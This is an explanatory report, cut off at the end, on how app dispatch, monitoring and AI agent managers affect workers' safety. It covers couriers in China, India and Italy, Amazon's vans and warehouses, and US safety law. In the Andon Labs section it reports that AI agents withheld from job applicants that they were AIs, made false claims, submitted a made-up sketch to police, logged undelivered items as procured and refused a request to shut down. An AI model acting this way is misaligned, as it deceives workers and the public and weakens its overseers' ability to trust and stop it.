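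Evidence about time pressure has similar problems. Xu, Ru and colleagues (2026) reviewed 47 sources in *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China*. In one of them, a survey in Hangzhou, riders took risks even when they knew a crash was likely, mainly because of tight deadlines and the need for income. In Guangzhou, the median rider worked 63 hours a week, and 40.8% had symptoms of cumulative fatigue. Working at least 55 hours a week was associated with fatigue and stress. Xu and colleagues emphasize that most of this research collected data at only one point in time and relied on riders' own reports. They call for studies that follow riders over time and use the platforms' records of working hours.

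More fatigued riders reported more near misses in *Occupational Fatigue and Multidimensional Traffic Risk Outcomes Among Motorcycle-Based Food Delivery Workers* (Kim, Park and Shim, 2026), a survey of 336 South Korean riders. Each extra point on a fatigue scale from 0 to 120 was associated with 0.016 points more on a five-point scale of near misses, after adjustment for age, hours and other factors. A rider whose fatigue was one standard deviation (27 points) above average would therefore score about 0.43 points higher on near misses, which is a moderate difference. The study did not count crashes, and the riders were volunteers.

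Unexpectedly, Korean riders who took less than an hour of breaks a day reported fewer near misses than those who took more than two hours. This does not show that rest is dangerous. Kim and colleagues note that couriers may count unpaid waiting for the next order as a break, and exhausted riders may rest more.

There is even less evidence on heat. Deshmukh (2026), in *インドのギグワーカー、高いリスクと乏しい保護*, reports that Janpahal, an Indian workers' rights group, surveyed 1,000 platform workers in ten cities with the Gig Workers Association. Of the 778 who said they had worked in extreme weather, 97% said heat affected their ability to work, and about three-quarters described a moderate or severe effect on productivity and safety. The survey did not compare injuries on hot and cool days.

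Park, Pankratz and Behrer (2021) used Californian workers' compensation claims to estimate that injuries across all industries are roughly 10 to 15% more likely on days above 38°C than on mild days. Those claims largely exclude app couriers, who are mostly independent contractors. The effect on couriers could well be larger, since they work outdoors and a moment of inattention in traffic can be fatal.

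A courier's simplest protection against extreme heat is to stop working in the early afternoon. But Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Why gig workers can’t choose working hours even in extreme weather*, reports that Indian gig workers are losing the power to choose their hours, which is especially hard on women who took the work because it fitted around their duties at home.

### China: from fines to points

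China has gone furthest in changing the software. Courier crashes had been a public issue there for years. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, cites a 2017 report of one serious injury or death involving a delivery driver in the city every 2.5 days. A former Meituan courier told the site that finishing on time was often impossible without running red lights. After a magazine investigation caused an outcry in 2020, Meituan and its rival Ele.me, now called Taobao Flash Shopping, promised couriers some extra minutes for deliveries.

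Platforms took longer to end fines for late deliveries. Meituan began replacing them for some riders in 2022. In December 2024, it started trials in the city of Quanzhou for crowdsourced riders, who choose when to log on. On 26 November 2026, China's official trade union federation announced that 18 platforms with more than 25 million workers in total had signed agreements on work rules and algorithms, according to *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商* (赵, 2026). Meituan and Taobao Flash Shopping have now ended fines for lateness altogether.

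Under Meituan's replacement system, riders lose points for late deliveries and earn them for punctual ones. A rider with too few points must take training or is temporarily cut off from orders. A single late order now costs a rider much less than before, so riders should be less tempted to run a red light to deliver on time. But a rider close to suspension could lose a day's income instead of part of one fee, and may hurry more than before. The effect on safety depends on how many points riders lose per late order and how reliably the software excuses delays they didn't cause.

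In some trial cities, the share of late orders rose by only about 0.8% after fines for late delivery ended, while complaints fell 12%, according to 中国宁波网's *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026). This suggests that the fines did little for punctuality. It doesn't show that crashes fell, and the platforms have published no crash figures that would show whether they did. One rider told the Ningbo news site that he no longer panicked at red lights. Another, who was usually on time, said the change made little difference to him and that he would rather have five or ten more minutes per order.

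The platforms have begun to give riders some of that time. Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026) reports that since late July 2026, the app in parts of Suzhou has extended riders' deadlines by the time they spend waiting at red lights, and that the platforms have promised trials in Beijing. A rider in Tianjin said that orders usually due in 30 minutes were given about 50 in heavy rain, according to Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026). Xinhua is the state news agency and had reason to look for contented riders, but any rider can easily check whether the app shows a longer deadline.

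Sixth Tone reports that platforms will also assume an average speed of no more than 15 km/h when they calculate the arrival time shown to customers. If that cap applied to the courier's allowance in the earlier example, the allowance for the four-kilometre trip could not fall below 16 minutes, one minute more than the lowest figure in that example. A courier who obeyed every light would still be four minutes late unless the app also added time for waiting at lights.

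Meituan has dealt with fatigue more directly. Its app suggests a rest after eight hours and logs the rider off after twelve, according to 云飞. But only time with an order in hand counts toward these limits, and a twelve-hour daily limit still allows 84 hours a week, far above the Guangzhou median of 63. Riders can presumably also switch to another company's app.

These changes leave open who should pay when a hurried rider breaks the law. In *Reducing Traffic Incidents in Meal Delivery*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2022) modelled fines for traffic incidents and found that fining the platform, but not its drivers, gave the best result for society, because the platform would then quote longer delivery times. The published version, *Reducing Traffic Incidents in Meal Deliveries*, adds that the fine must not be so high that it undermines the service's coverage. The reasoning is sound for speeding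 caused by tight deadlines, but a driver who faces no fine might still speed to fit in more orders, and the result depends on how strongly the model's drivers respond to deadlines compared with pay.

### India: the ten-minute promise

Gig workers in India protested on 31 December 2025 for safer conditions and against delivery models that put speed first. Two weeks later, Labour Minister Mansukh Mandaviya asked Blinkit, Zepto, Swiggy and Zomato to drop rigid delivery times, and they agreed to remove such commitments from their advertisements and social media, according to Bizz Buzz's *Blinkit axes ultra-fast 10-min deliveries after govt nudge* (2026). Blinkit replaced its slogan about 10,000 products in ten minutes with one about 30,000 products at the customer's doorstep. Brut's *Blinkit Drops 10-Minute Delivery Claim After Govt Flags Safety Issues* reports that gig workers welcomed the decision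 and said strict time targets had pushed them to take risks on the road.

Blinkit maintained that fast delivery neither pressures riders nor encourages unsafe driving, according to Telangana Today's *Blinkit drops 10-minute delivery claim amid worker welfare concerns* (2026). Deepinder Goyal, the founder of its parent company Eternal, had said around the time of the protests that shops close to customers make the speed possible and that riders see no countdown. He said riders cover about two kilometres in eight minutes, an average of 15 km/h.

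That pace is reasonable, since the rider would need to average only 20 km/h while moving, even with two minutes at red lights. So the distance to the customer matters more than the advertised delivery time, and a ten-minute delivery from a nearby depot could be safer than a thirty-minute one from a restaurant across town. But an average doesn't show the bad trips, such as those delayed by a flooded street or a locked gate. Not showing riders a timer also helps less if slow deliveries reduce their pay or later access to work.

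The January agreement changed little about the service itself. The News Minute's *Blinkit drops 10-minute delivery claim, other platforms to follow suit?* pointed out at the time that Blinkit had removed the claim but kept the fast deliveries. In June, Amazon announced plans to expand its ultra-fast service from just over 15 Indian cities to more than 300 cities and towns, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon’s Rapid Delivery Push Triggers $15 Billion Rout for Eternal, Swiggy* (2026). In late November, Shriram (2026), in *The price of convenience*, still described ten-minute delivery apps as an ordinary part of life.

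The state of Maharashtra is considering a stronger measure that would bring delivery platforms under its rules for motorcycle taxis. One obstacle is that some low-powered electric scooters may not count as motor vehicles under national law (Pathak, *Maharashtra Plans To Bring Swiggy, Zomato And Quick-Commerce Platforms Under Bike-Taxi Rules*).

### Italy: the orders against Foodinho

In Italy, the data-protection authority, Garante Privacy, acted before any safety regulator did. In 2021 it fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million and ordered it to correct how its software scored riders and assigned work. Foodinho gave riders an "excellence" score, and those with higher scores could book shifts first.

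Garante Privacy opened a second investigation into Foodinho after a young rider died in a road accident during a delivery in Florence in 2022 and the company's system sent him a message deactivating his account. In its *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), the authority fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders, banned the use of facial recognition to check their identity, and required trained staff to review any decision to block or deactivate an account.

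Human review of this kind, which the EU's Platform Work Directive also provides for, can help a rider who loses access to work after a breakdown or a slow trip in the rain. But data-protection law covers whether a company uses personal data fairly and accurately. A delivery deadline based on accurate data can still be too short to meet safely, and Garante Privacy did not set a safe one.

By 2026, the main pressure on Glovo in Italy came from criminal prosecutors in Milan, and the dispute had moved to pay. In February, a judge placed the company under judicial control over wages that prosecutors considered too low for a dignified life. *Glovo, la Procura di Milano contro l'algoritmo* (Vinciguerra, 2026) reports that in August Glovo asked the judge to end the control and offered its roughly 40,000 riders €14 an hour instead of €10, with at least €3 per delivery. The prosecutors objected that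 the software would apply the hourly rate only to a capped measure of working time, defined by Glovo, that leaves out an average of three hours in every ten.

If they are right, a rider paid €14 an hour for seven of every ten hours worked earns €9.80 per hour worked. The method also matters for safety because, if the cap reflects how long the software expects a delivery to take, a rider who slows down for rain is not paid for the extra minutes, even if the delay does not affect a score or lead to a fine.

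### Cameras and scores in parcel vans

Parcel drivers face closer monitoring than most food couriers, and some of it is meant to prevent crashes. Since 2021, Amazon has put cameras in the vans of the contractors who deliver its parcels. Software checks the video for speeding, tailgating, missed stop signs and distraction, and warns the driver. The results also count towards a safety score, which can affect the contractor's bonus.

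Systems that monitor drivers can improve driving. In 2011 Hickman and Hanowski published a study of two American trucking companies whose managers used video recordings to coach drivers. Risky events per mile fell by more than a third at one company and about half at the other, though the study had no control group. In a 2017 controlled trial by Bell and colleagues at NIOSH, warning lights in the cab made no significant difference by themselves, but drivers who also received coaching from a supervisor took fewer risks. Both studies measured risky driving rather than crashes, which are rarer and so harder to study. Amazon said that accidents fell 48% in its 2020 pilot, but it has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the cameras were the cause.

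These drivers also have to finish their routes. In 2021 the news site Motherboard reported that some of Amazon's contractors told drivers to run an earlier scoring app for only part of the shift so that they could drive faster for the rest. Amazon called this unacceptable and said the vast majority of drivers could finish safely within their scheduled hours. Drivers also complained that the cameras penalised them when another car cut them off or when they looked at a side mirror.

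Amazon's injury rate in parcel delivery is below average, but it leaves out the van drivers, who work for contractors that report injuries separately. The rate therefore can't establish whether the cameras prevent more injuries than the routes cause. The company could use its scoring data to check whether drivers speed and brake hard more often on days with more stops per hour. If they do, it has evidence that the routes are too long and could shorten them before coaching anyone. It would need to compare the same drivers on light and heavy days, since managers may give the longest routes to the best drivers.

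## What have AI agents done when put in charge of workers?

A dispatch app tells couriers where to go and by when, but an AI supervisor can also hire them, answer their questions and suggest how to do the job. The best-documented cases come from Andon Labs, a start-up that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses to find out how they fail. It began with vending machines, and by August 2025 it had installed seven in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In April 2026 it opened two businesses with human staff, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

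### The shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and told an agent called Luna to open a shop and make a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. It gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. The shop, Andon Market, sells books, candles, prints and games. Luna runs it through email, a phone line and security cameras.

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Such a short call leaves little time to find out whether someone has a bad back or has been trained to use a ladder. Luna didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, because disclosing this would "likely deter good applicants". It hired two full-time workers, according to Lichtenberg's Fortune article *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending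 machine* (2026). Pirate Wires (2026) reported that by August it had hired at least three people, one of them part-time.

The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee asking someone to come in. It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront, apparently after making a mistake in a location menu. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Luna told a reporter that the shop sold tea, which it doesn't, and claimed to have signed the lease.

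The Next Web reports that in June, two visitors from the digital psychiatry division of a Boston hospital tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The employee on duty couldn't take cash or a card because nobody had authorised it, and the visitors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email. The employee might have had the same difficulty getting permission to close early because of a gas smell or a threatening customer.

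### Who dismissed the late employee

In July 2026 Andon Labs dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The details are less dramatic than the many reports that credited the firing to Claude, the Anthropic model behind Luna, including *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026).

Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before hiring the worker, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further ones to dismissal. The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and at that rate the third late arrival would come, on average, by about the fourth shift. But Luna recorded only six of the 17 and let the rest pass, apparently including some serious ones. On one shift when the worker was alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late.

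The handbook was no longer in Luna's working memory. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at each step, so an agent that runs for months has to store most of its notes elsewhere, and a stored rule has no effect unless something prompts the agent to search for it.

| Step | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Wrote the rule on lateness | Luna |
| Asked for a search for the rule and a review of the worker | Andon Labs staff |
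| Proposed a formal warning | Luna |
| Replied that earlier formal talks with the worker had failed | Andon Labs staff |
| Recommended dismissal | Luna |
| Reviewed the recommendation and told the worker | Andon Labs staff |

The fourth row comes from 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), a Chinese summary of the TIME report. The Next Web says that Luna had itself issued warnings and arranged extra training over several months. Both accounts could be true, but neither makes clear how much of the disciplinary history was Luna's work. Pirate Wires quotes Andon Labs as acknowledging that Luna "needed a nudge from us".

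Andon Labs is the legal employer of everyone in the shop and guarantees their pay. Its co-founder and chief executive, Lukas Petersson, said the company would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical. Human staff therefore had the final decision, and they had also started the review and supplied the fact that changed its outcome. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna said it also refers changes to opening hours, large purchases and policy to a human board, but its claim to have signed a lease makes it an unreliable source on its own limits. Staff schedules are among the decisions mostly made without human input, according to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post written by Luna.

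Petersson said a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. Colleagues also described Luna as lenient, and it had told staff not to worry too much about being late. One told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". According to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, however, other workers found the experience "nauseating and disgusting".

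Luna was lenient, whereas the complaint about Amazon is that its software counts every idle minute. A lenient supervisor causes less fear, which may well reduce stress and hurrying. But a supervisor that overlooks eleven late arrivals could also overlook a blocked fire exit. Luna's leniency also came at least partly from poor memory, which developers are trying to improve. With a daily reminder of the handbook, Luna might have issued a warning in the worker's first week. LobsterBlog quotes Petersson telling TIME that models are "increasingly being trained to be more ruthless".

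### The eggs in Stockholm

According to AP (2026), human baristas make the coffee and serve customers in the Stockholm café, while an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, handles nearly everything else, including hiring and stock. Andon Labs reported in its own post, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, that Mona ordered 120 eggs in the first week of stocking the café, although it had no stove. When the staff told Mona they couldn't cook the eggs, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode.

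The staff were probably right. High-speed ovens usually combine hot air with microwaves, which can heat the water inside an egg faster than the steam can escape. The egg may burst in the oven or afterwards, when someone picks it up or cuts into it. In 2017 the acoustics consultants Anthony Nash and Lauren von Blohn reheated nearly 100 boiled eggs in a microwave oven, and about 30% exploded outside the oven when pierced. A barista would have been holding the egg at about that point, and could have been burned on the hands, face or eyes.

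Mona, the supervisor, proposed an unsafe method of work, and the workers stopped it. The problem began with a purchasing error: Mona had ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. The eggs would spoil unless somebody found a way to cook them, so Mona looked for a method using the equipment available. Improvising to rescue a bad plan is a common cause of injuries at work, and human managers do it too. But a human manager standing in that kitchen would have seen that there was no stove before ordering the eggs, and would quite likely have known that eggs can explode in a microwave.

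The baristas' knowledge was the only control that worked, and knowledge is among the weakest controls because it depends on who is on shift. The risk of eggs exploding is also unusually well known. But many people don't know that bleach gives off chlorine gas when mixed with an acidic descaler, so a new barista might follow an agent's instruction to clean a stained sink with bleach straight after pouring descaler into it.

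It also helped that the staff felt free to object. They later set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see the strange things Mona had ordered. Few workers could mock their manager's decisions in front of customers and expect to keep their shifts. A barista on probation, working alone on a busy morning, might have put the eggs in the oven rather than object.

Still, Mona's suggestion came up in a conversation, so the staff could settle the matter by explaining the problem. That works only if the agent replies, and a worker with a burn can't wait. In San Francisco, Luna sometimes failed to reply to the two visitors' emails, according to The Next Web.

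Petersson told Fortune that the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour protection authorities. The inspectors may have looked mainly at the premises and employment terms. Lichtenberg doesn't report whether they examined Mona's instructions to staff.

### Which failures could injure someone

Many of the best-known errors, such as Mona's order of 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, pose no risk to workers except from carrying the goods. Others would be dangerous in a workplace with heavier loads or machinery.

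Lack of physical perception is probably the agents' most serious limitation. Luna has cameras, but a camera over the till doesn't show how heavy a box is or how hot a storeroom is. Agents can also make up details they can't perceive. Mona applied to the Swedish police for permission to put tables outside and enclosed a made-up sketch of a street it had never seen, according to Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*. A made-up floor plan could endanger workers, because someone following it to an emergency exit would have less time to correct the error than police have when reviewing an application.

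AI agents can also create false records. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists tested Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that bought supplies. When it received more simultaneous requests than it could handle, it recorded items as procured when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the conference. If an agent recorded a forklift inspection in the same way, the forklift would go back into use unchecked, with records showing that it had been inspected. Vendo also refused a staff member's request to shut itself down and hand control back to a human. Refusing may have been sensible, since the journalists were deliberately trying to trick it and one had forged a letter. But workers supervised by an AI agent need a dependable way to reach a person in an emergency.

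Forgetting a safety rule does more harm than forgetting an attendance rule. Luna's handbook shows that an agent can write a rule in its own words and still not be influenced by it. A ban on lifting alone could likewise have no effect, even if the employer put it in the agent's instructions and reasonably believed that was enough. Testing the agent on its first day wouldn't reveal the problem, because the rule would still be in its working memory.

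Scheduling errors harm workers by leaving shifts understaffed. A boutique without staff stays shut, but a warehouse that loses its rota has to run the shift with too few people, who lift more, rest less and may have to work alone.

It is less clear whether surveillance harmed Luna's staff. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident database that does not represent its official views, treats the monitoring as a harm in itself. Constant monitoring is a recognised psychosocial risk, though employees who call their job the easiest they have had don't sound very strained by it. The cameras could also help if an agent noticed that a lone worker had fallen. But Luna failed to record most of the late arrivals despite the cameras, so staff were monitored without getting much of the attention that might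 have justified it.

### Agents in warehouses and on hiring sites

Larger employers have mostly kept a manager between the agent and the workers. In October 2025 Amazon announced Project Eluna, an AI agent that advises the people who run its warehouses, and said it would pilot it in Tennessee during the holiday season. A manager could ask Eluna where to move staff to avoid a bottleneck, and could reject its recommendation, for instance because the proposed workers had been lifting all morning. An agent that is given only the backlog will tend to send people to the busiest station, which may also be the most tiring one. If it also had each worker's lifting record, it could plan job rotation.

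RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical errands. The Wired journalist Reece Rogers offered his services there, earned nothing in two days, and found that most of the tasks were publicity for AI companies. The site is therefore hardly an important employer yet. But someone hired this way works alone, for an agent whose only information about the place and the person comes from a profile and a few messages. There is no colleague to point out that an instruction is dangerous, and it may be unclear who, if anyone, owes the worker a safety duty.

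### Do people obey an AI manager?

The baristas refused Mona's suggestion, but experiments with machines in authority give mixed results. In 2013, Cormier, Newman and colleagues at the University of Manitoba gave 27 people a deliberately tedious job, renaming computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes. When participants wanted to stop, either a human experimenter or a small humanoid robot pressed them to continue. With the human, 86% kept going to the end, compared with 46% with the robot.

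Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023) studied responses to unethical instructions in four experiments with 1,701 participants. People consistently followed these instructions less often when they came from an AI supervisor than from a human one. One reason seems to be that participants attributed less of a mind to the AI. This is mildly reassuring, but it may not apply to unsafe instructions, which often look like ordinary work and may harm only the person who carries them out, while unethical ones are easy to recognise and usually harm someone else.

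The most worrying result comes from a 2016 experiment at Georgia Tech, in which Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide people to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in, although half had just watched it guide them badly. In further tests, most people did not leave by the familiar route even when the robot directed them to a dark room with no visible exit. Perhaps they assumed that a machine installed for emergencies had information they lacked. Workers could assume the same about an agent with access to the building's cameras and plans.

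People also seem to work differently when software supervises them. Schlund and Zitek (2024) ran four experiments on monitoring, with nearly 1,200 participants. Those who believed an AI was watching them felt less autonomy than those who believed a person was, and were more inclined to resist. In one experiment, people under AI monitoring also came up with fewer ideas when brainstorming. Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) ran a field experiment at a company that gave employees feedback on their work. AI-generated feedback improved performance, but telling employees that it came from an AI reduced the benefit. For safety, employers should tell them anyway, because people can hardly judge when to distrust an instruction if they don't know what produced it.

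None of these experiments had an AI manager tell paid workers to do something physically dangerous, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to allow it. Researchers could approximate this with a staged task that only appears dangerous. They would need to vary the time pressure and whether refusing costs workers money, because the Stockholm baristas differed from most workers in both respects.

### What language models know about hazards

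Mona was trying to use up eggs, and apparently nothing in the task prompted a check for danger. Its model probably had information about steam pressure, since a current language model will almost certainly answer no if asked directly whether it is safe to microwave a whole egg.

LabSafety Bench, a test by Zhou, Yang and colleagues first released in 2024, found a similar gap between answering questions and spotting hazards. It has 765 multiple-choice questions on laboratory safety, based on OSHA rules, and 404 realistic lab scenarios in which a model must identify hazards or predict the consequences of an unsafe action. Of the 19 models tested, the commercial ones did well on multiple choice, but no model scored above 70% at identifying the hazards in a scenario. Today's models are considerably stronger and would presumably score higher. Multiple choice is still the wrong test for an AI supervisor,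 which has to notice hazards without being given four possible answers or told that the question is about safety.

Oviedo-Trespalacios and colleagues (2023) asked specialists to judge ChatGPT's advice in nine cases, including fatigue when operating heavy machinery and job demands that lead to burnout. They found some incorrect or potentially harmful statements, and a tendency to stress what individuals should do for themselves. The model they tested is now very old, but newer models would be worth checking for the same tendency, because an agent that controls the rota can shorten a tired driver's shift, which is better than just advising the driver to sleep more.

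### How much such small trials can prove

Nobody has reported an injury at either Andon Labs business, but this is almost no evidence of how safe they are. Suppose two full-time employees worked in the San Francisco shop for 20 weeks, or 1,600 hours in total. American warehouses other than Amazon's had 3.7 injuries per 100 full-time workers (200,000 hours) in 2024. At that rate, the shop would be expected to have 0.03 injuries (3.7 × 1,600 ÷ 200,000). Even a far more dangerous shop would probably have had none. By a standard statistical rule, an employer with no injuries can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates that would have produced three or more on average. For the shop, those are rates of at least 375 injuries per 100 full-time workers a year (3 × 200,000 ÷ 1,600). To rule out even double the warehouse rate, an employer would need about 81,000 hours without an injury, or about 40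 people working full-time for a year.

The working conditions are also unusually gentle, because the staff have guaranteed pay and a human employer who follows the agent closely, and journalists visit often. The shop is not busy. The news site SFGate found no customers when it visited in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), and the shop's bank balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186 in its first five months. The trial therefore can't show what pace Luna would set if the shop were busy, or whether it would start cutting breaks to reach the profit it was told to make.

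Publicity may distort the record too. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, wrote for the local site SFist that the shop has no clear purpose except marketing for Andon Labs. That is a little harsh, since the company has published embarrassing failures it could have kept quiet. But funny failures get more attention than dull ones, and a month of slightly unsafe shelf-stacking instructions would attract little. Andon Labs also has an interest in the outcome. Its profile on the site of the investor Y Combinator, *Andon Labs*, describes its goal as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop".

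The trials are much better at showing that a failure is possible than how often it happens. One proposal to cook eggs in a high-speed oven is enough to prove that a capable agent can suggest a dangerous method to real employees. Estimating the rate would require the full log of instructions. If Mona sent staff 20 instructions a day, 100 days would give 2,000, which a safety specialist could read in about a week. If four were dangerous, the rate would be about one in 500. That figure would be far more useful than a count of injuries in a café with a handful of baristas.

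## Can the pace of work break US safety law?

No American safety regulator appears to have brought a case over an AI agent's instructions to workers. The closest precedents concern Amazon's warehouses, where software tracks the pace of work and managers enforce it. Washington State cited the company four times over repetitive and hurried work, and lost at trial in 2024. Federal OSHA brought ten cases over similar physical strain and settled them in December 2024. A fast pace can still break the law in principle, but no regulator has yet proved that the pace at Amazon did.

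### The four elements

The General Duty Clause is a single sentence, and the test for breaking it comes mostly from court decisions. A leading one, from 1973, concerned a foreman who died after riding on the side of a loader. OSHA has to prove that:

1. a condition or activity at the workplace was a hazard to employees;
2. the employer or its industry recognised the hazard;
3. the hazard was killing or seriously injuring people, or was likely to;
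4. a feasible measure would have removed the hazard or materially reduced it.

The third element depends mainly on how severe an injury would be, and a back disorder that keeps someone off work for months will usually qualify. OSHA must also show that the employer knew or could have known of the condition, which raises separate questions when the supervisor is software.

In January 2023 the U.S. Department of Labor (2023) cited Amazon's delivery station in New Windsor, New York, under the clause. Workers there had to reach, twist and bend while lifting packages onto conveyor belts "at a high frequency", which put their lower backs at risk. The department listed measures it considered feasible, including a machine that tips a whole cart onto the belt, carts with adjustable platforms, job rotation and more breaks. It proposed a penalty of $15,625, then the maximum for a serious violation. The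 department treated frequency as part of the hazard but didn't mention quotas, scanners or discipline in the citation.

### Why a fast pace is harder to prove than a missing guard

OSHA has a specific standard for machine guards. If a saw has no guard and a worker can reach the blade, an inspector can prove most of the case with a photograph and doesn't need an expert to establish the hazard. No such standard exists for pace, so the regulator must first prove that a hazard exists. Amazon drew the same contrast in the Washington case. In court records quoted in The Chronicle's *Hazardous by design*, the company wrote that it was not "refusing to guard a frequently used buzz saw" and that the case instead involved "the complex world of ergonomics".

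Amazon has a point, because a back disorder is harder to trace to its cause than a cut from a saw. It can develop over months, in a person who also lifts children at home or has had a bad back for years. There is also no obvious point at which the pace of work becomes too fast. NIOSH's lifting equation gives a recommended limit, but exceeding it does not by itself break the law.

The fourth element, a feasible way to reduce the hazard, can be just as difficult to prove. In 1997 the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, the federal body that hears appeals against OSHA's citations, ruled in a case involving the biscuit maker Pepperidge Farm that repetitive work could be a recognised hazard under the General Duty Clause. It upheld citations over heavy lifting but dismissed those over repetitive hand work, because the company had already taken some measures and OSHA had not proved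 that further ones were feasible and would materially reduce the hazard. Slowing a production line is a continuing expense, unlike buying a machine guard, because the slower line needs more workers for as long as it runs.

A federal ergonomics standard would have made such cases easier. OSHA issued one in November 2000, but Congress repealed it in March 2001, before employers had to comply with its main requirements. Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which also bars an agency from issuing a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a new law allows it. OSHA has relied on the General Duty Clause for these injuries ever since.

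Washington State similarly adopted its own ergonomics rule in 2000, and voters repealed it three years later through Initiative 841. SuperValu, a grocery company, then argued that the initiative also barred the state from citing employers for musculoskeletal injuries caused by ergonomic hazards. The state's Supreme Court disagreed, according to HeraldNet's *Court upholds safety rules*, because the initiative had left the state's version of the General Duty Clause unchanged. That ruling allowed the cases against Amazon. In 2023 the legislature restored a limited power to write ergonomics rules for industries with high rates of these injuries, but this came too late for the Amazon citations.

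### Washington's inspections

The Washington State Department of Labor and Industries (L&I) opened its first inspection in November 2020, at an Amazon warehouse in DuPont that had the highest injury rate of the company's US warehouses. Its experts saw workers pull cages weighing 270 to 320 kg. Some workers said they had at most 12 seconds to pass each item to the next stage. Some items weighed 70 pounds (32 kg), although the supposed limit was 50 pounds (23 kg).

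Strategic Organizing Center's *Amazon on trial* lists the four citations L&I issued to Amazon: DuPont in May 2021, Sumner in December 2021, DuPont again in January 2022 and Kent in March 2022. The first three carried fines of $7,000 each. For Kent, L&I fined Amazon $60,000 and classed the violation as "willful", meaning the employer knowingly broke the law or was plainly indifferent to safety. According to Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center* (2022), the violation was willful because three earlier citations for similar hazards had already put the company on notice. Amazon was still contesting all three.

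Kent was the strongest of the four cases. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries (L&I) examined 12 processes there and found serious hazards in 10. In its citation, L&I (2022) addressed each of the ten, then added an eleventh item about pace. It alleged that Amazon pressed workers to keep up a very high pace without adequate recovery time, and that there was a "direct connection" between the company's monitoring and discipline systems and musculoskeletal disorders. Most of the remedies L&I suggested were equipment, such as vacuum lifts and height-adjustable platforms, but it also suggested setting the pace of each process by ergonomic analysis. The Kent citation comes much closer than the New Windsor one to treating algorithmic management itself as the hazard.

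Amazon refused to let inspectors attach electronic monitors to workers at Kent until a King County judge ordered it not to interfere, according to the Attorney General of Washington's *Department's Opposition to Motion to Stay Abatement*. The state's lawyers said L&I had never collected so much data in an ergonomics inspection.

### What the experts measured at Kent

L&I hired two occupational physicians and an ergonomist from the University of California. Harrison, Rempel and Harris Adamson (2022) described their methods under oath in *Declaration*. They filmed the jobs, weighed boxes, measured postures and forces, and used a lumbar motion monitor, a device worn on the back that records how far and how fast the spine bends and twists. For several jobs, they compared the lifting rate with the NIOSH equation.

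| Job at Kent | Lifts per minute | What the NIOSH equation allows |
|---|---|---|
| Unloading trailers with a powered conveyor | 15.6 | No safe weight at this rate |
| Stacking boxes on pallets | 10.6 | 8 for items up to 1.1 kg, 3 for items up to 3.4 kg |
| Scanning outbound parcels | 19 | 15 at most, even if everything else about the lift is ideal |
| Loading outbound trailers | 12 to 15 | No safe weight for more than an hour |

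The conveyor in the first row was one of Amazon's safety improvements. It removed some awkward postures but introduced others and, according to Harrison and colleagues, "dramatically increased the rate of work". An employer that counts the conveyor as a control but ignores the faster rate could easily record a reduction in risk that didn't happen.

The lifting equation is a poor fit for the small items that pickers and stowers mostly handle, so the experts used limits on hand activity and arm fatigue from ACGIH, an American association of industrial hygienists. The average item weighed well over what they calculated as acceptable for a woman weaker than three-quarters of women. They recommended using these methods to set the pace of both jobs, and programming the robotic shelves to keep heavy items near waist height.

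They also surveyed 51 workers. About half rated their exertion as somewhat hard or worse, and 61% felt at least moderately fatigued by the end of the day. Eighteen reported pain in the previous week, and 12 of them had taken medication for it. The responses show that the work was tiring, but workers in pain may well be overrepresented because the inspectors came after complaints and asked about pain.

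One of the experts' arguments about pace may rest on a misreading. An Amazon manager said the company gives workers training and support only when their performance falls below "95% of an employees' peers". Harrison and colleagues took this to mean that everyone had to reach 95% of the average, and called the target far too high. But Amazon told the Senate that it compares workers with one another and that the slowest 5% may face discipline. Suppose pickers average 300 items an hour, with a standard deviation of 40 and a normal distribution. About 35% of pickers would fall below the experts' threshold of 285 items, while 5% would fall below Amazon's threshold of 234. The stricter rule would put pressure on a large part of the workforce every week. Amazon's records of who received a warning would show which rule it applies.

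### Two years of argument before a decision

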